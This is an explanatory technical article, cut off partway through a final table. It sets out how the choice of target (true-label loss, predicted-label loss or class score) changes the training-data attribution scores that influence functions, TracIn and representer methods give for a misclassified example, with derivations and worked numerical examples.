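# Explaining a model's prediction versus explaining its error in training-data attribution

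## What does training-data attribution measure, and what must be chosen first?

Training-data attribution methods connect a machine-learning model's behaviour to the examples it learned from. Such a method starts with one number computed from the trained model, such as its loss on a test image, and scores every training example by how much that example changed the number. Researchers use the scores to explain single outputs, find mislabelled or poisoned data, and decide which data to keep.

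Before scoring training examples, someone has to choose which number the scores will explain. Papers call this number the model output function, the measurement function or the observable; "target" is a shorter name. The obvious targets tend to give similar scores when the model gets a test example right, but they can give very different scores when it gets one wrong, and a training example that supports one target may oppose another.

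### A cat that the model calls a dog

Take an image classifier with three classes, cat, dog and rabbit, and give it a photograph of a cat. The network turns the pixels into three raw numbers, one per class, known as class scores or logits. Suppose they come out as 1 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for rabbit. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

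$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_k$ is the score of class $k$ and $p_k$ is its probability. The probabilities are about 0.24 for cat, 0.67 for dog and 0.09 for rabbit. Dog has the highest probability, so it is the predicted label. The true label is cat, the class the dataset records for the photograph, though this record may be wrong because annotators make mistakes.

The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a label. It is 1.41 for "cat" and 0.41 for "dog". During training, the loss is always computed for the recorded label. For a test example that the model has misclassified, we can choose which label to use.

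Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss. The gradient of the loss, $\nabla_\theta L$, lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter increases. In the simplest procedure, gradient descent, each step moves the parameters a small distance against the gradient of the loss on the training examples in use, and the learning rate $\eta$ scales the step. Engineers usually save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, during training.

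### The counterfactual, and its price

Most attribution methods aim to answer the counterfactual question of what would change if a training example were absent. The direct way to find out is to delete the example, retrain the model and compare the results. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024) defines the score of a training example $z$ as the test loss of the model trained without $z$ minus the test loss of the model trained with it. A positive score means that including $z$ lowers the loss.

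Computing these scores by retraining takes one full training run per training example. CIFAR-10, a small standard image dataset, has 50,000 training images, so a complete set of scores would need 50,000 retrained models. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that the procedure is infeasible for large language models. The retraining doesn't depend on the target, so the same retrained models could be used to compute scores for any target. Methods that need less compute also keep the choice of target separate from the most demanding computation.

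### Two estimates that avoid retraining

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought an old tool from robust statistics to this problem. They do not delete $z$. They give it slightly more weight, adding $\epsilon L(z,\theta)$ to the average training loss, and work out how the best parameters move as $\epsilon$ grows from zero. At a minimum of the training loss the gradients of all the examples cancel. The extra weight upsets the balance, and the parameters have to shift until the gradients cancel again. To first order the shift is

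$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how steeply that loss climbs in each direction away from the minimum. Multiplying by its inverse makes the shift large in directions where the other training examples offer little resistance, and small where they offer a lot.

What remains is to find out what the shift does to the target. Write the target as $T(\theta)$ and let it be a loss for now. By the chain rule, its change is its own gradient times the shift in the parameters, which gives the influence score

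$$\text{score}(z) = \nabla_\theta T(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

Deleting $z$ from a set of $n$ examples amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the score divided by $n$ estimates how much the target would rise if $z$ were removed. Koh and Liang's formula has a minus sign because they report the effect of adding weight; Sindlinger and colleagues explain the flip in a footnote. The sign convention is the first thing to check when comparing two papers. The derivation also assumes that the training loss is strictly convex and that the model is at its exact minimum, which is usually not true of neural networks.

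TracIn, a method from Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, needs no minimum. It follows the training run that actually took place. Whenever a step of gradient descent uses $z$, the parameters move by $-\eta\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$, and a test loss therefore falls by roughly $\eta$ times the dot product of the test example's gradient with that of $z$. The score of $z$ is the sum of these reductions over every step that used it. Since nobody keeps the parameters from every step, the practical version sums over $k$ saved checkpoints:

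$$\text{TracIn}(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla_\theta T(\theta_i) \cdot \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_i)$$

with $\theta_i$ the parameters at checkpoint $i$ and $\eta_i$ the learning rate around that time. The dot product is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, so that a step which lowers the loss on $z$ lowers the test loss too.

TracIn and influence functions estimate slightly different things. In TracIn's idealised form, the scores of all the training examples add up to the total fall in test loss over training. An influence function estimates the effect of removing a training example. Garima and colleagues give near-duplicates as a case where the difference matters, because deleting one of several copies may change almost nothing even though the copies together had a large effect.

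### Where the target enters

In both formulas, the training example contributes $\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$, the gradient of the loss on its own recorded label, because training minimised that loss. The Hessian also comes from the training set. The target enters only through $\nabla_\theta T$. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026), a paper on image-generating diffusion models, explains that the Hessian and the training gradient together approximate the change in the parameters, while the target's gradient measures how that change affects the quantity of interest. Switching the target from the loss on "cat" to the loss on "dog" therefore changes only $\nabla_\theta T$ (once per checkpoint for TracIn).

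The computation needed to replace the target depends on the method. Koh and Liang first multiply the inverse Hessian by the test example's gradient and then take the dot product of the result with each training gradient, so a second target requires a second multiplication and another round of dot products. MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the influence function exactly by differentiating backwards through the entire training run. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), this requires a separate backward pass through the run for every prediction of interest.

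Changing the loss can change more than the target. To know which documents taught each fact, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on invented facts in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They then computed the gradients from the negative log-odds, $-\log[p/(1-p)]$, instead of cross-entropy. In one example, this moved a document that stated the fact from rank 582 out of 1,000 to rank 1. The test side cannot explain the move, because each query there has a one-token answer. For a single token, the gradients of the two losses point the same way and differ only by the factor $1-p$, which rescales every document's score equally. The reordering must come from the training documents, where $p$ varies from token to token and cross-entropy gives almost no weight to tokens that the model already predicts with confidence.

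*Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) presents a well-known method with a built-in target, the class score. It considers a network whose last layer is trained with an L2 penalty, which adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. At a stationary point of that training, each class score of a test example is exactly a sum of contributions from the training examples. Training example $i$ contributes $\alpha_i f_i^{\top} f_t$, called its representer value. Here $f_i$ and $f_t$ are the features that reach the last layer for the training and the test example, and $\alpha_i$ is large when a small change in that class's score would still change the training loss on example $i$ a lot. A training photograph therefore makes one contribution to the dog score and another to the cat score. The method does not divide a loss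 among the training examples, and Garima and colleagues remark that it is unclear how it could be made to explain one.

### Proponents, opponents and the older words

A proponent is a training example with a positive score, and an opponent is one with a negative score. Having a proponent in the training set lowers the target if it is a loss and raises it if it is a class score. For a class score, replacing $T$ with minus the class score keeps the two formulas above consistent.

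The terms come from Garima and colleagues, who wanted something more neutral than Koh and Liang's vocabulary. Koh and Liang call a training point "helpful" if removing it raises the test loss and "harmful" if removing it lowers the loss. These words are awkward when the test label is wrong. If a cat photograph is labelled "dog", the "helpful" training examples are the ones that push the model towards that wrong label.

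Yeh and colleagues call training examples excitatory if they raise a class score and inhibitory if they suppress it. On a correctly classified test example, these correspond to proponents and opponents for the loss, but Garima and colleagues warn that the correspondence reverses on a misclassified one. For the cat photograph, a training picture of a dog that raises the dog score is excitatory for the prediction. It will typically also lower the probability of "cat", which makes it an opponent for the loss on "cat". The survey by Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, treats "proponents" and "excitatory examples" as synonyms. This matters little for correct predictions, but people often use attribution to study errors, where treating the terms as synonyms can reverse a ranking of training examples.

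### What papers say and what they measure

Koh and Liang open with the question "Why did the system make this prediction?" Their formula differentiates the loss at a test point, using the point's recorded label. When the model is right, the recorded label is the same as the predicted one, so it doesn't matter which is used. But the model got several of their test points wrong, including the handwritten digit on which they first compare estimated influence with actual retraining.

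Another example involves hospital patients. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict readmission, after removing 20 of the 24 children from the data so that three of the remaining four had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patients on the list. The child who had not been readmitted had a large positive score, and the three who had been readmitted had large negative ones. These signs make sense as an account of the loss on the recorded outcome, because the three readmitted children pushed the model away from the right answer. They look backwards as an explanation of the prediction, since those three are presumably why the model forecast readmission. Koh and Liang wanted to find the children "responsible" for the errors,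 so a loss-based score suited their purpose, but the word "prediction" is a misleading description of what it explains.

Attribution papers still often measure loss when they set out to explain a prediction. Nguyen and colleagues describe attribution as explaining a model's predictions, but define the standard score as the change in the prediction's "correctness", measured by the loss on the correct answer. Sindlinger and colleagues report that most earlier work uses the loss on the test example as its target, and they do the same.

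Other papers leave the choice of output function open in their theory and fix it later, sometimes for convenience. In *TRAK* (2023), Park, Georgiev and colleagues define attribution for any model output function and say that the right one depends on the setting. When they extend their method to more than two classes, they choose the log-odds of the correct class, which lets them treat the whole problem as one binary regression. They justify this choice by noting that labels are always available, even for test examples. Ilyas and Engstrom allow any function from a model to a single number and give the loss on a test sample as an example. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) makes the choice in an appendix, explaining that some measurement functions work better than others in practice, and also uses the log-odds of the correct class for most of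 its classification tasks. It is reasonable for a benchmark to use a target that a method can estimate well, but a person whose photograph was misclassified may care about a different one.

The available data sometimes determine which quantity to attribute. The loss on the true label can't be computed when that label is missing, and for this case Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, suggest comparing the model's outputs directly. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) instead uses the loss on the model's predicted label for its unlabelled inputs.

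The mathematics allows the predicted label to replace the true one. Hammoudeh and Lowd note in their definitions that a test example's label can be any value. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) uses this freedom to explain why a text classifier made a particular prediction. It takes the loss on the label that the model predicted "rather than the ground truth" and keeps the rest of Koh and Liang's formula. A positive score in the paper means that removing the training example would make the model less confident in its prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct.

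For the cat photograph, there are three candidate targets. The true-label loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to "cat". The predicted-label loss is the same expression with "dog" in place of "cat". The class score of the predicted class is the raw number the network produced for "dog", before the softmax converted the scores for cat, dog and rabbit into probabilities.

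## How do the three targets differ, and when do they rank training examples alike?

Let $t$ be the true class of a test example and $q$ the class the model predicts. For the misclassified photograph, $t$ is cat and $q$ is dog. The true-label loss is $-\log p_t$, the predicted-label loss is $-\log p_q$, and the class score of the prediction is $s_q$.

Attributing the true-label loss shows which training examples moved the model towards "cat" and which moved it away. Attributing the predicted-label loss shows which examples made the model more confident in "dog". Attributing the class score shows which examples raised the raw output for dog, whatever they did to the outputs for cat and rabbit. The softmax depends only on differences between the outputs, so a training example can raise the dog output and still make the model less confident in "dog".

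### The gradient of the loss on any label

Putting the softmax formula into the loss on a label $c$ gives

$$-\log p_c = -s_c + \log\sum_k e^{s_k}$$

The derivative of the logarithm on the right, with respect to any one class score $s_k$, is that class's probability $p_k$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta(-\log p_c) = \sum_k p_k \nabla_\theta s_k - \nabla_\theta s_c$$

The sum is the same for every label, and only the last term depends on $c$.

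The scores from influence functions, and from TracIn at a single checkpoint, are linear in the target's gradient, so the formula for gradients carries over to scores. For one training example, let $a_k$ be its attribution score for the class score $s_k$, positive if the example raises $s_k$. Let $b_c$ be its attribution score for the loss on label $c$, positive if the example lowers that loss. Then

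$$b_c = a_c - \sum_k p_k a_k$$

A training example is a proponent for the loss on label $c$ if it raises the score of class $c$ by more than it raises the average class score, with each class weighted by the probability the model gives it.

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives the same subtraction from one step of gradient descent on one training example. To first order, the step changes the test example's log-probabilities by $-\eta$ times a product of three factors, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. One factor is the error on the training example, meaning the model's probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the recorded label and 0 elsewhere. Another measures how strongly changing the training example's class scores affects the test example's class scores. The third subtracts the probability-weighted average score change from each class's score change, as in the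 formula for $b_c$. Ren illustrates this with handwritten digits and a deliberately large learning rate. One step on a picture of a 4 also raised the probability of "4" for a picture of a 9, but barely changed the prediction for a picture of a 0. The picture of a 4 is therefore a proponent of a wrong label for the picture of a 9.

### What separates the two loss lists

Subtracting the true-label score from the predicted-label score removes the average:

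$$b_q - b_t = a_q - a_t$$

The right-hand side is the attribution score for the gap $s_q - s_t$, dog's lead over cat, and doesn't depend on the other classes. A training example that raises the dog and cat scores equally gets the same attribution score in both loss lists. The examples whose attribution scores differ most between the lists are those that most shifted the model toward one of these two classes over the other.

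This identity does not depend on a gradient approximation. The term $\log\sum_k e^{s_k}$ appears in both losses and cancels, so $\log p_q - \log p_t$ equals $s_q - s_t$ exactly. The identity therefore also holds for attribution scores computed by deleting an example and retraining.

Suppose a classifier with only two classes gives a cat photograph 0.3 for cat and 0.7 for dog, and a training picture of a dog raised the dog score by one unit and left the cat score alone. The average of the picture's effects, weighted by the classifier's probabilities, is 0.7. Its predicted-label score is $1 - 0.7 = 0.30$ and its true-label score is $0 - 0.7 = -0.70$. The difference between them, 1.00, is the picture's effect on the gap between the dog and cat scores.

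### With two classes, one list is the other reversed

Now weight each label's loss score by the label's probability and add them up. Each $b_c$ is a deviation from a weighted average, and such deviations cancel under the same weights:

$$\sum_c p_c\, b_c = 0$$

No training example can be a proponent for every label, because probabilities add up to one. To first order, a training example raised the probability of class $c$ by $p_c b_c$, and any gain for one class must be offset by losses among the others.

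If there are only two classes, the sum has two terms and

$$b_q = -\frac{p_t}{p_q}\, b_t$$

The ratio $p_t/p_q$ depends only on the test example, so it is the same for all training examples. Multiplying every score in the true-label list by $-p_t/p_q$ therefore gives the predicted-label list, with the order reversed and the scores shrunk. For the dog picture above, $-0.70$ times $-0.3/0.7$ gives $+0.30$.

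Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *AIDE*, prove this relation as a lemma for binary classification with logistic loss. They compare a test example with a copy that has the opposite label. Both losses depend on the parameters only through $p$, the probability of the positive class, so their gradients lie along the same line, and the ratio of the gradients is the ratio of the losses' derivatives with respect to $p$. The derivative is $-1/p$ for the positive label and $1/(1-p)$ for the negative one, so the ratio of positive to negative is $-(1-p)/p$, or minus the odds of the negative class. If "cat" is the positive label, the true-label score is therefore $-0.7/0.3$ times the predicted-label score, which is the equation above rearranged.

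Nematov and colleagues conclude that a training example can be a strong opponent because it strongly supports the opposite label, because the model is confident in its wrong answer, or both. But the model's confidence can't make one training example a stronger opponent than another, because the odds multiply all their scores by the same factor. It does explain why confident errors come with large true-label scores. If the model gives the true class a probability of 0.01, each training example's true-label score is 99 times as large as its predicted-label score.

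Nematov and colleagues say that an example with positive influence supports the prediction, but they define influence using the loss for the actual class. By the lemma, when the model is wrong, an example that "supports the prediction" in this sense counts against the predicted label.

### Why three classes are enough to break the reversal

With more classes, the equation for the predicted-label score has an extra term:

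$$b_q = -\frac{p_t\, b_t + \sum_{k\neq t,q} p_k\, b_k}{p_q}$$

The sum over the remaining classes is different for each training example, so multiplying one list by a single factor does not give the other. Suppose a training picture's only effect was to lower the cat photograph's rabbit score by one unit. The probabilities of "cat" and "dog" would both rise. The picture would score 0.09, the probability of "rabbit", under both losses, making it a proponent of both the right label and the wrong one.

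The true-label and predicted-label lists are closer to exact reversals of each other when the training examples move less probability into or out of the other classes. If cat and dog share 0.99 of the probability, the other classes can lose at most 0.01, so most training examples that raise the probability of one will lower the probability of the other. In a problem with 1,000 classes, the model may give its top guess 0.3 and the true class 0.02. By the identity, $0.3\,b_q + 0.02\,b_t$ plus the contributions of the 998 other classes is then zero, which only weakly constrains how the two scores relate. For such an error, reversing the true-label list is a poor substitute for computing the predicted-label list.

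These statements change slightly if the loss scores come from deleting an example and retraining. Their weighted sum is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without the example, rather than zero. This divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is never negative and is tiny when the predictions barely change. With two classes, the order still reverses exactly, because $p_t$ falls whenever $p_q$ rises, but the ratio between the scores is only approximately $p_t/p_q$.

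### Probability, log-probability and log-odds

Some papers attribute the probability of a class, others its logarithm, and others its log-odds $\log[p/(1-p)]$. At one set of parameters the choice among these does not affect the ranking. All three increase with $p_q$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, p_q = p_q\,\nabla_\theta \log p_q, \qquad \nabla_\theta \log\frac{p_q}{1-p_q} = \frac{1}{1-p_q}\,\nabla_\theta\log p_q$$

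When $p_q = 0.7$, each training example's score for the probability is 0.7 times its score for the log-probability, and its score for the log-odds is 3.3 times that score. All three targets therefore rank the training examples in the same order. They also give the same order under exact retraining if each deletion is followed by a single training run, because the log-probability and log-odds both increase with $p_q$.

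Park and colleagues attribute the log-odds of the correct class, $f$, and write the cross-entropy loss as $\log[1+e^{-f}]$, which falls whenever $f$ rises. For one test example and one model, the two targets therefore give the same list of proponents and opponents. Both targets concern the correct class, so on a misclassified example this list differs from the one for the predicted class.

The class score $s_q$ doesn't belong to this family. An appendix to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* writes the log-odds in terms of the class scores, which makes the difference visible. For class $q$ the expression is

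$$\log\frac{p_q}{1-p_q} = s_q - \log\sum_{k\neq q} e^{s_k}$$

The log-odds is the class score minus a smoothed maximum of all the competing class scores. Attributing $s_q$ alone leaves out the competition.

Suppose the two-class photograph example has a second training picture, which raised the dog score by 2 and the cat score by 3. This picture ranks above the first one by dog score, because the first raised it by only 1. But since the second picture raised the cat score even more, its predicted-label score is $2 - (0.3\times 3 + 0.7\times 2) = -0.30$, which makes it an opponent of the model's confidence in "dog". A training example that raises all the class scores equally changes no probability, yet it can rank first by class score.

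The word "logit" is used for two different quantities. Many binary classifiers have a single raw output, which a sigmoid turns into the probability of the positive class. That output is the log-odds, so attributing it ranks training examples the same way as attributing the probability. Park and colleagues start from this case, where their output function needs only the input, not its label. A network with one output per class has several logits, and in general none of them is a log-odds.

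### When equal rankings come apart

These equivalences hold for one test example at one set of parameters, because a factor such as $p_q$ or $1/(1-p_q)$ is then the same for every training example. TracIn adds up scores from several checkpoints, and the factor changes between them, so the rankings can differ.

Suppose the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.5 at one checkpoint and 0.9 at a later one, with equal learning rates. Training example A contributes 0.30 to the log-probability at the first checkpoint and nothing at the second. Example B contributes nothing at the first and 0.20 at the second. Converting each contribution at its own checkpoint and then adding gives these totals:

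| Target | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of "dog" | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability of "dog" | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Log-odds of "dog" | 0.60 | 2.00 |

A ranks first for the log-probability, and B ranks first for the other two targets. The log-odds gives the most extra weight to checkpoints where the model is already confident.

The two-class reversal can fail for the same reason. Suppose a training example scores $+0.5$ for the true-label loss at a checkpoint where the classes are equally likely, and $-0.9$ at one where the model gives the true class probability 0.3. Its predicted-label scores are then $-0.5$ and $+0.39$. The totals are $-0.40$ for the true label and $-0.11$ for the predicted label, so the example is an opponent for both. The identity for the gap contains no probabilities, so it still holds for the totals, and the predicted-label total exceeds the true-label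 total by the total for $s_q - s_t$.

Averaging over retrained models can also make probability and loss rank training sets differently. Park and colleagues test attribution methods by training five models on each of 100 random halves of the training set and averaging the five outputs before ranking the halves. Suppose there are only two models per half. If both models trained on one half give the correct class a probability of 0.5, the average probability is 0.5 and the average loss is 0.69. If the models trained on another half give it 0.02 and 0.99, the average probability is 0.505 and the average loss is 1.96, so the second half ranks better by probability but worse by loss. A method fitted to average probability may therefore predict a different ordering from a method fitted to average loss.

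The rankings can also differ within a single model when someone adds scores over several test examples, for instance to find the training examples that did the most harm across all of a classifier's errors. The factor between the log-odds and the loss is different for each error, so the ranking by summed log-odds scores may not match the ranking by summed loss scores. Cross-entropy gives more weight than the log-odds does to errors in which the true class had a low probability.

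### The same relation in regression

A model that predicts a single number, such as a house price, has no rival labels, but its prediction and its error are still different targets. Let $\hat y$ be the prediction and $y$ the recorded value. The gradient of the squared error $(\hat y - y)^2$ is $2(\hat y - y)\nabla_\theta\hat y$. If $a$ is a training example's attribution score for the prediction, positive when the example raises it, then its score for the squared error is

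$$b = 2\,(y - \hat y)\,a$$

The factor $y - \hat y$ is the signed residual of the test example. If a house sold for 300,000 and the model priced it at 350,000, the residual is negative. A training house that pushed the prediction up is then an opponent for the error, and one that pulled it down is a proponent. If the model had priced the house at 250,000, these roles would be swapped. At any one set of parameters, the error therefore ranks the training examples in either the same order as the prediction or the reverse order.

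The scores for the squared error also depend on the size of the residual, and all shrink to zero as the prediction approaches the recorded value. The scores for the prediction need not shrink. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* attributes the absolute error $|\hat y - y|$ in its regression experiments. The gradient of the absolute error depends on the residual only through its sign, so the scores have the same magnitude as those for the prediction.

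*Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) describes a method called LeafInfSP. Gradient boosting adds small decision trees one after another, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left. Each tree sorts the examples into groups called leaves and adds the same value to the prediction for every example in a leaf. LeafInfSP adds up a training example's effects on the leaf values used to predict the test example, then multiplies the total by the derivative of the loss at the final prediction. Because this derivative is the same for every training example, the ranking for the loss is either the same as the ranking for the prediction or its exact reverse.

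BoostIn, which Brophy and colleagues adapted from TracIn, multiplies by the derivative at each stage and then sums the results. If the first trees price a house too low and later ones price it too high, the residual changes sign during training. A training house that raised the price throughout then counts as a proponent at first and an opponent later, and its total depends on the stages at which it had the most effect. In *AXIL*, Geertsema and Lu (2023) write TracIn for boosted trees under squared error as the product of the two examples' residuals, summed over the trees in which they share a leaf. A training example helps in such a tree if the model's current predictions are too low for both examples or too high for both.

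A model that predicts several numbers has a residual for each one. The loss score is then a weighted sum of several prediction scores, so, as with three classes, the simple reversal no longer holds.

### Splitting a class score into shares

In Yeh and colleagues' setting, a class score is exactly a sum of contributions from the training examples, and we can find those contributions from the gradient of the cross-entropy loss.

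The last layer computes each class score as $s_k = w_k^{\top} f$, where $f$ holds the features that reach the layer and $w_k$ the weights for class $k$. Write $[y_i = k]$ for 1 if training example $i$ has the label $k$, and for 0 otherwise. The derivative of that example's loss with respect to its own class score for $k$ is $p_k(x_i) - [y_i = k]$. At a stationary point the gradient with respect to $w_k$, including the $2\lambda w_k$ from the L2 penalty, is zero:

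$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(p_k(x_i) - [y_i=k]\big) f_i + 2\lambda w_k = 0$$

Solving for $w_k$ and multiplying by the features of the test example gives

$$s_k = \sum_i \alpha_{ik}\, f_i^{\top} f_{\text{test}}, \qquad \alpha_{ik} = \frac{[y_i=k] - p_k(x_i)}{2\lambda n}$$

Each term of the sum is a representer value, and each training example has one per class. An example's weight $\alpha_{ik}$ is positive for its own label and negative for every other class. All its weights are close to zero if the model already fits the example confidently.

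Each training example's weights add up to zero over the classes, and so do each input's class scores. With two classes, this means $s_t = -s_q$, so the class score is half the log-odds. No training example could then raise both scores, as the second training picture did in the earlier example, and attributing $s_q$ would rank training examples the same way as attributing the probability. With three or more classes, the two rankings can differ.

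The loss has no similar sum, because its term $\log\sum_k e^{s_k}$ mixes the contributions of all the training examples and does not separate into a part for each. Geertsema and Lu also note that the decomposition applies to the scores but not to the final output. The gap $s_q - s_t$, which measures the model's preference for "dog" over "cat", is a difference of two sums, so it can be divided exactly among the training examples even though neither loss can.

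To score training examples by their effect on the loss, Brophy and colleagues fit an L2-penalised model to imitate the boosted trees. They then subtract one training example's representer value from this model's score and recompute the loss. The change in the loss is the example's influence. These changes do not add up to the loss, so they are not shares of it. In a binary problem, the loss moves in one direction as the score rises, so ranking examples by influence gives the same order as ranking them by representer value, or the reverse order.

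Geertsema and Lu prove a related result for boosted trees under squared error. If the structure of the trees stays fixed, each prediction is a weighted sum of the training targets. For example, suppose a leaf in a single tree holds three houses that sold for 200,000, 300,000 and 400,000. The tree predicts their mean of 300,000, to which the middle house contributes 100,000. If the middle house were removed and the leaf averaged again, the prediction would still be 300,000. An example's contribution to a prediction is therefore different from the effect of removing it, and Geertsema and Lu state that their weights do not measure the latter.

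Papers also differ in how they write the representer formula. Hammoudeh and Lowd use "representer value" for the weight $\alpha_i$ alone, while Yeh and colleagues use it for the whole product. Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey also uses the product's entry for the test example's label. If a cat is misclassified as a dog, this gives the contributions to the cat score rather than the higher dog score. An appendix to the TracIn paper takes the derivative of the loss at the test example instead of the training example. In that version, all training examples would have the same weight for a given class, so their ranking would depend only on how similar their features are to the test example's.

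### Do excitatory and inhibitory examples swap roles?

The formulas make it possible to check the remark by Garima and colleagues that excitatory and inhibitory examples swap roles when the model is wrong. For a fair comparison, take TracIn at one checkpoint and use only the gradients of the last layer, so that both methods look at the same weights. Let $\pi_k$ be the probability that the model gives to class $k$ for the training example, and $p_k$ the probability it gives to class $k$ for the test example. Up to the learning rate, the training example's score for the true-label loss is then $f_i^{\top} f_{\text{test}}$ times

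$$B = [y_i=t] - \pi_t - p_{y_i} + \sum_k p_k \pi_k$$

The representer value for the predicted class is the same feature product times $[y_i=q] - \pi_q$, apart from the constant $1/(2\lambda n)$.

With two classes, $B = -2p_q([y_i=q]-\pi_q)$. The factor $-2p_q$ is negative and the same for all training examples, so it reverses their order. Every example that is excitatory for "dog" is an opponent for the loss on "cat", and every inhibitory one is a proponent.

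With more classes, half of the swap still holds if the last layer's features are never negative. This is true of many networks, where the features come out of a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The feature product then cannot be negative, so the training examples that are excitatory for "dog" all have the label "dog". For these, $B$ is $-\pi_t - p_q$ plus a weighted average of the test example's probabilities. Because dog is the predicted class, $p_q$ is the largest of these probabilities, so the average cannot exceed it. $B$ is therefore negative, and all excitatory examples are opponents for the true-label loss, though their order in the two lists can differ.

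Inhibitory examples are less predictable. A training picture of a rabbit is inhibitory for "dog", so by the remark it should be a proponent for the loss on "cat". Suppose the model gives that picture 0.3 for cat and 0.1 for dog. For the cat photograph, $B$ is then about $-0.20$, so the rabbit picture is also an opponent. A training step on it pushes the model away from labelling a somewhat cat-like picture "cat". If the model instead gives it 0.1 for cat and 0.3 for dog, $B$ is about $+0.09$ and the picture is a proponent, in line with the remark.

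On correct predictions, excitatory examples should be proponents and inhibitory ones opponents, but there are similar exceptions. For example, a rabbit picture that looks somewhat like a dog has a slightly negative representer value for "cat". It may still lower the loss on a correctly classified cat photograph if dog is the closest rival class and the rabbit picture lowers the dog score. Even the guarantee for excitatory examples does not hold for TracIn over several checkpoints or all the layers, or for an influence function with its Hessian. With more than two classes, someone who has representer values and wants proponents for the loss has to compute those proponents separately.

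## What do the lists look like for one misclassified example?

Suppose a classifier is given a photograph of a cat and assigns probabilities of 0.3 to cat, 0.6 to dog and 0.1 to fox, so it wrongly predicts "dog". Five training images are enough to show how the choice of target changes the lists of proponents and opponents.

The calculation uses TracIn at one checkpoint, with only the gradients of the last layer. It leaves out the learning rate, which would multiply every score equally. It also assumes that each training image's features have a dot product of 1 with those of the test photograph, so all five images count as equally similar to it. The scores therefore differ only because of the training images' labels and the model's predictions for those images.

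### Five training images

For a training image, let $r$ be the residual: a vector with 1 for the recorded label and 0 elsewhere, minus the model's probabilities. If an image has the label "cat" and the model gives it 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox, then in that order

$$r = (1, 0, 0) - (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) = (0.3, -0.2, -0.1)$$

A gradient step on this training image adds $\eta r_k$ times the image's features to the last layer's weights for class $k$. The test photograph's score for class $k$ then changes by $\eta r_k$, because the two images' features have a dot product of 1. So the entries of $r$ are the changes in the photograph's cat, dog and fox scores per unit of learning rate.

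| Training image | Recorded label | Model's probabilities (cat, dog, fox) | Residual $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, an ordinary cat | cat | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | (0.3, −0.2, −0.1) |
| B, an ordinary dog | dog | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | (−0.1, 0.2, −0.1) |
| C, a cat mislabelled "dog" | dog | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | (−0.7, 0.8, −0.1) |
| D, a fox the model takes for a cat | fox | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | (−0.5, −0.1, 0.6) |
| E, a fox the model takes for a dog | fox | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | (−0.1, −0.5, 0.6) |

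The model makes the same predictions for A and C, and only their labels differ. D and E have correct labels, but the model gets both wrong.

### Calculating the scores

When the target is the dog score, a training image's attribution score is the dog entry of $r$. When the target is the loss on a label, the score is the dot product of $r$ with the test photograph's residual for that label. That residual is $(1,0,0) - (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) = (0.7, -0.6, -0.1)$ for "cat" and $(-0.3, 0.4, -0.1)$ for "dog".

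Garima and colleagues derive this shortcut in an appendix. For a fully connected layer, the dot product of two loss gradients equals the dot product of the residuals multiplied by the dot product of the layer's inputs. The software library Captum includes a fast version of TracIn that uses this shortcut.

For C, the mislabelled cat, the two loss scores are

$$\text{"cat"}: \; (-0.7)(0.7) + (0.8)(-0.6) + (-0.1)(-0.1) = -0.49 - 0.48 + 0.01 = -0.96$$

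$$\text{"dog"}: \; (-0.7)(-0.3) + (0.8)(0.4) + (-0.1)(-0.1) = 0.21 + 0.32 + 0.01 = 0.54$$

For D, the fox that the model takes for a cat, they are

$$\text{"cat"}: \; (-0.5)(0.7) + (-0.1)(-0.6) + (0.6)(-0.1) = -0.35 + 0.06 - 0.06 = -0.35$$

$$\text{"dog"}: \; (-0.5)(-0.3) + (-0.1)(0.4) + (0.6)(-0.1) = 0.15 - 0.04 - 0.06 = 0.05$$

The same arithmetic gives the remaining rows.

| Training image | True-label loss ("cat") | Predicted-label loss ("dog") | Dog score |
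|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary cat | 0.34 | −0.16 | −0.2 |
| B, ordinary dog | −0.18 | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| C, cat mislabelled "dog" | −0.96 | 0.54 | 0.8 |
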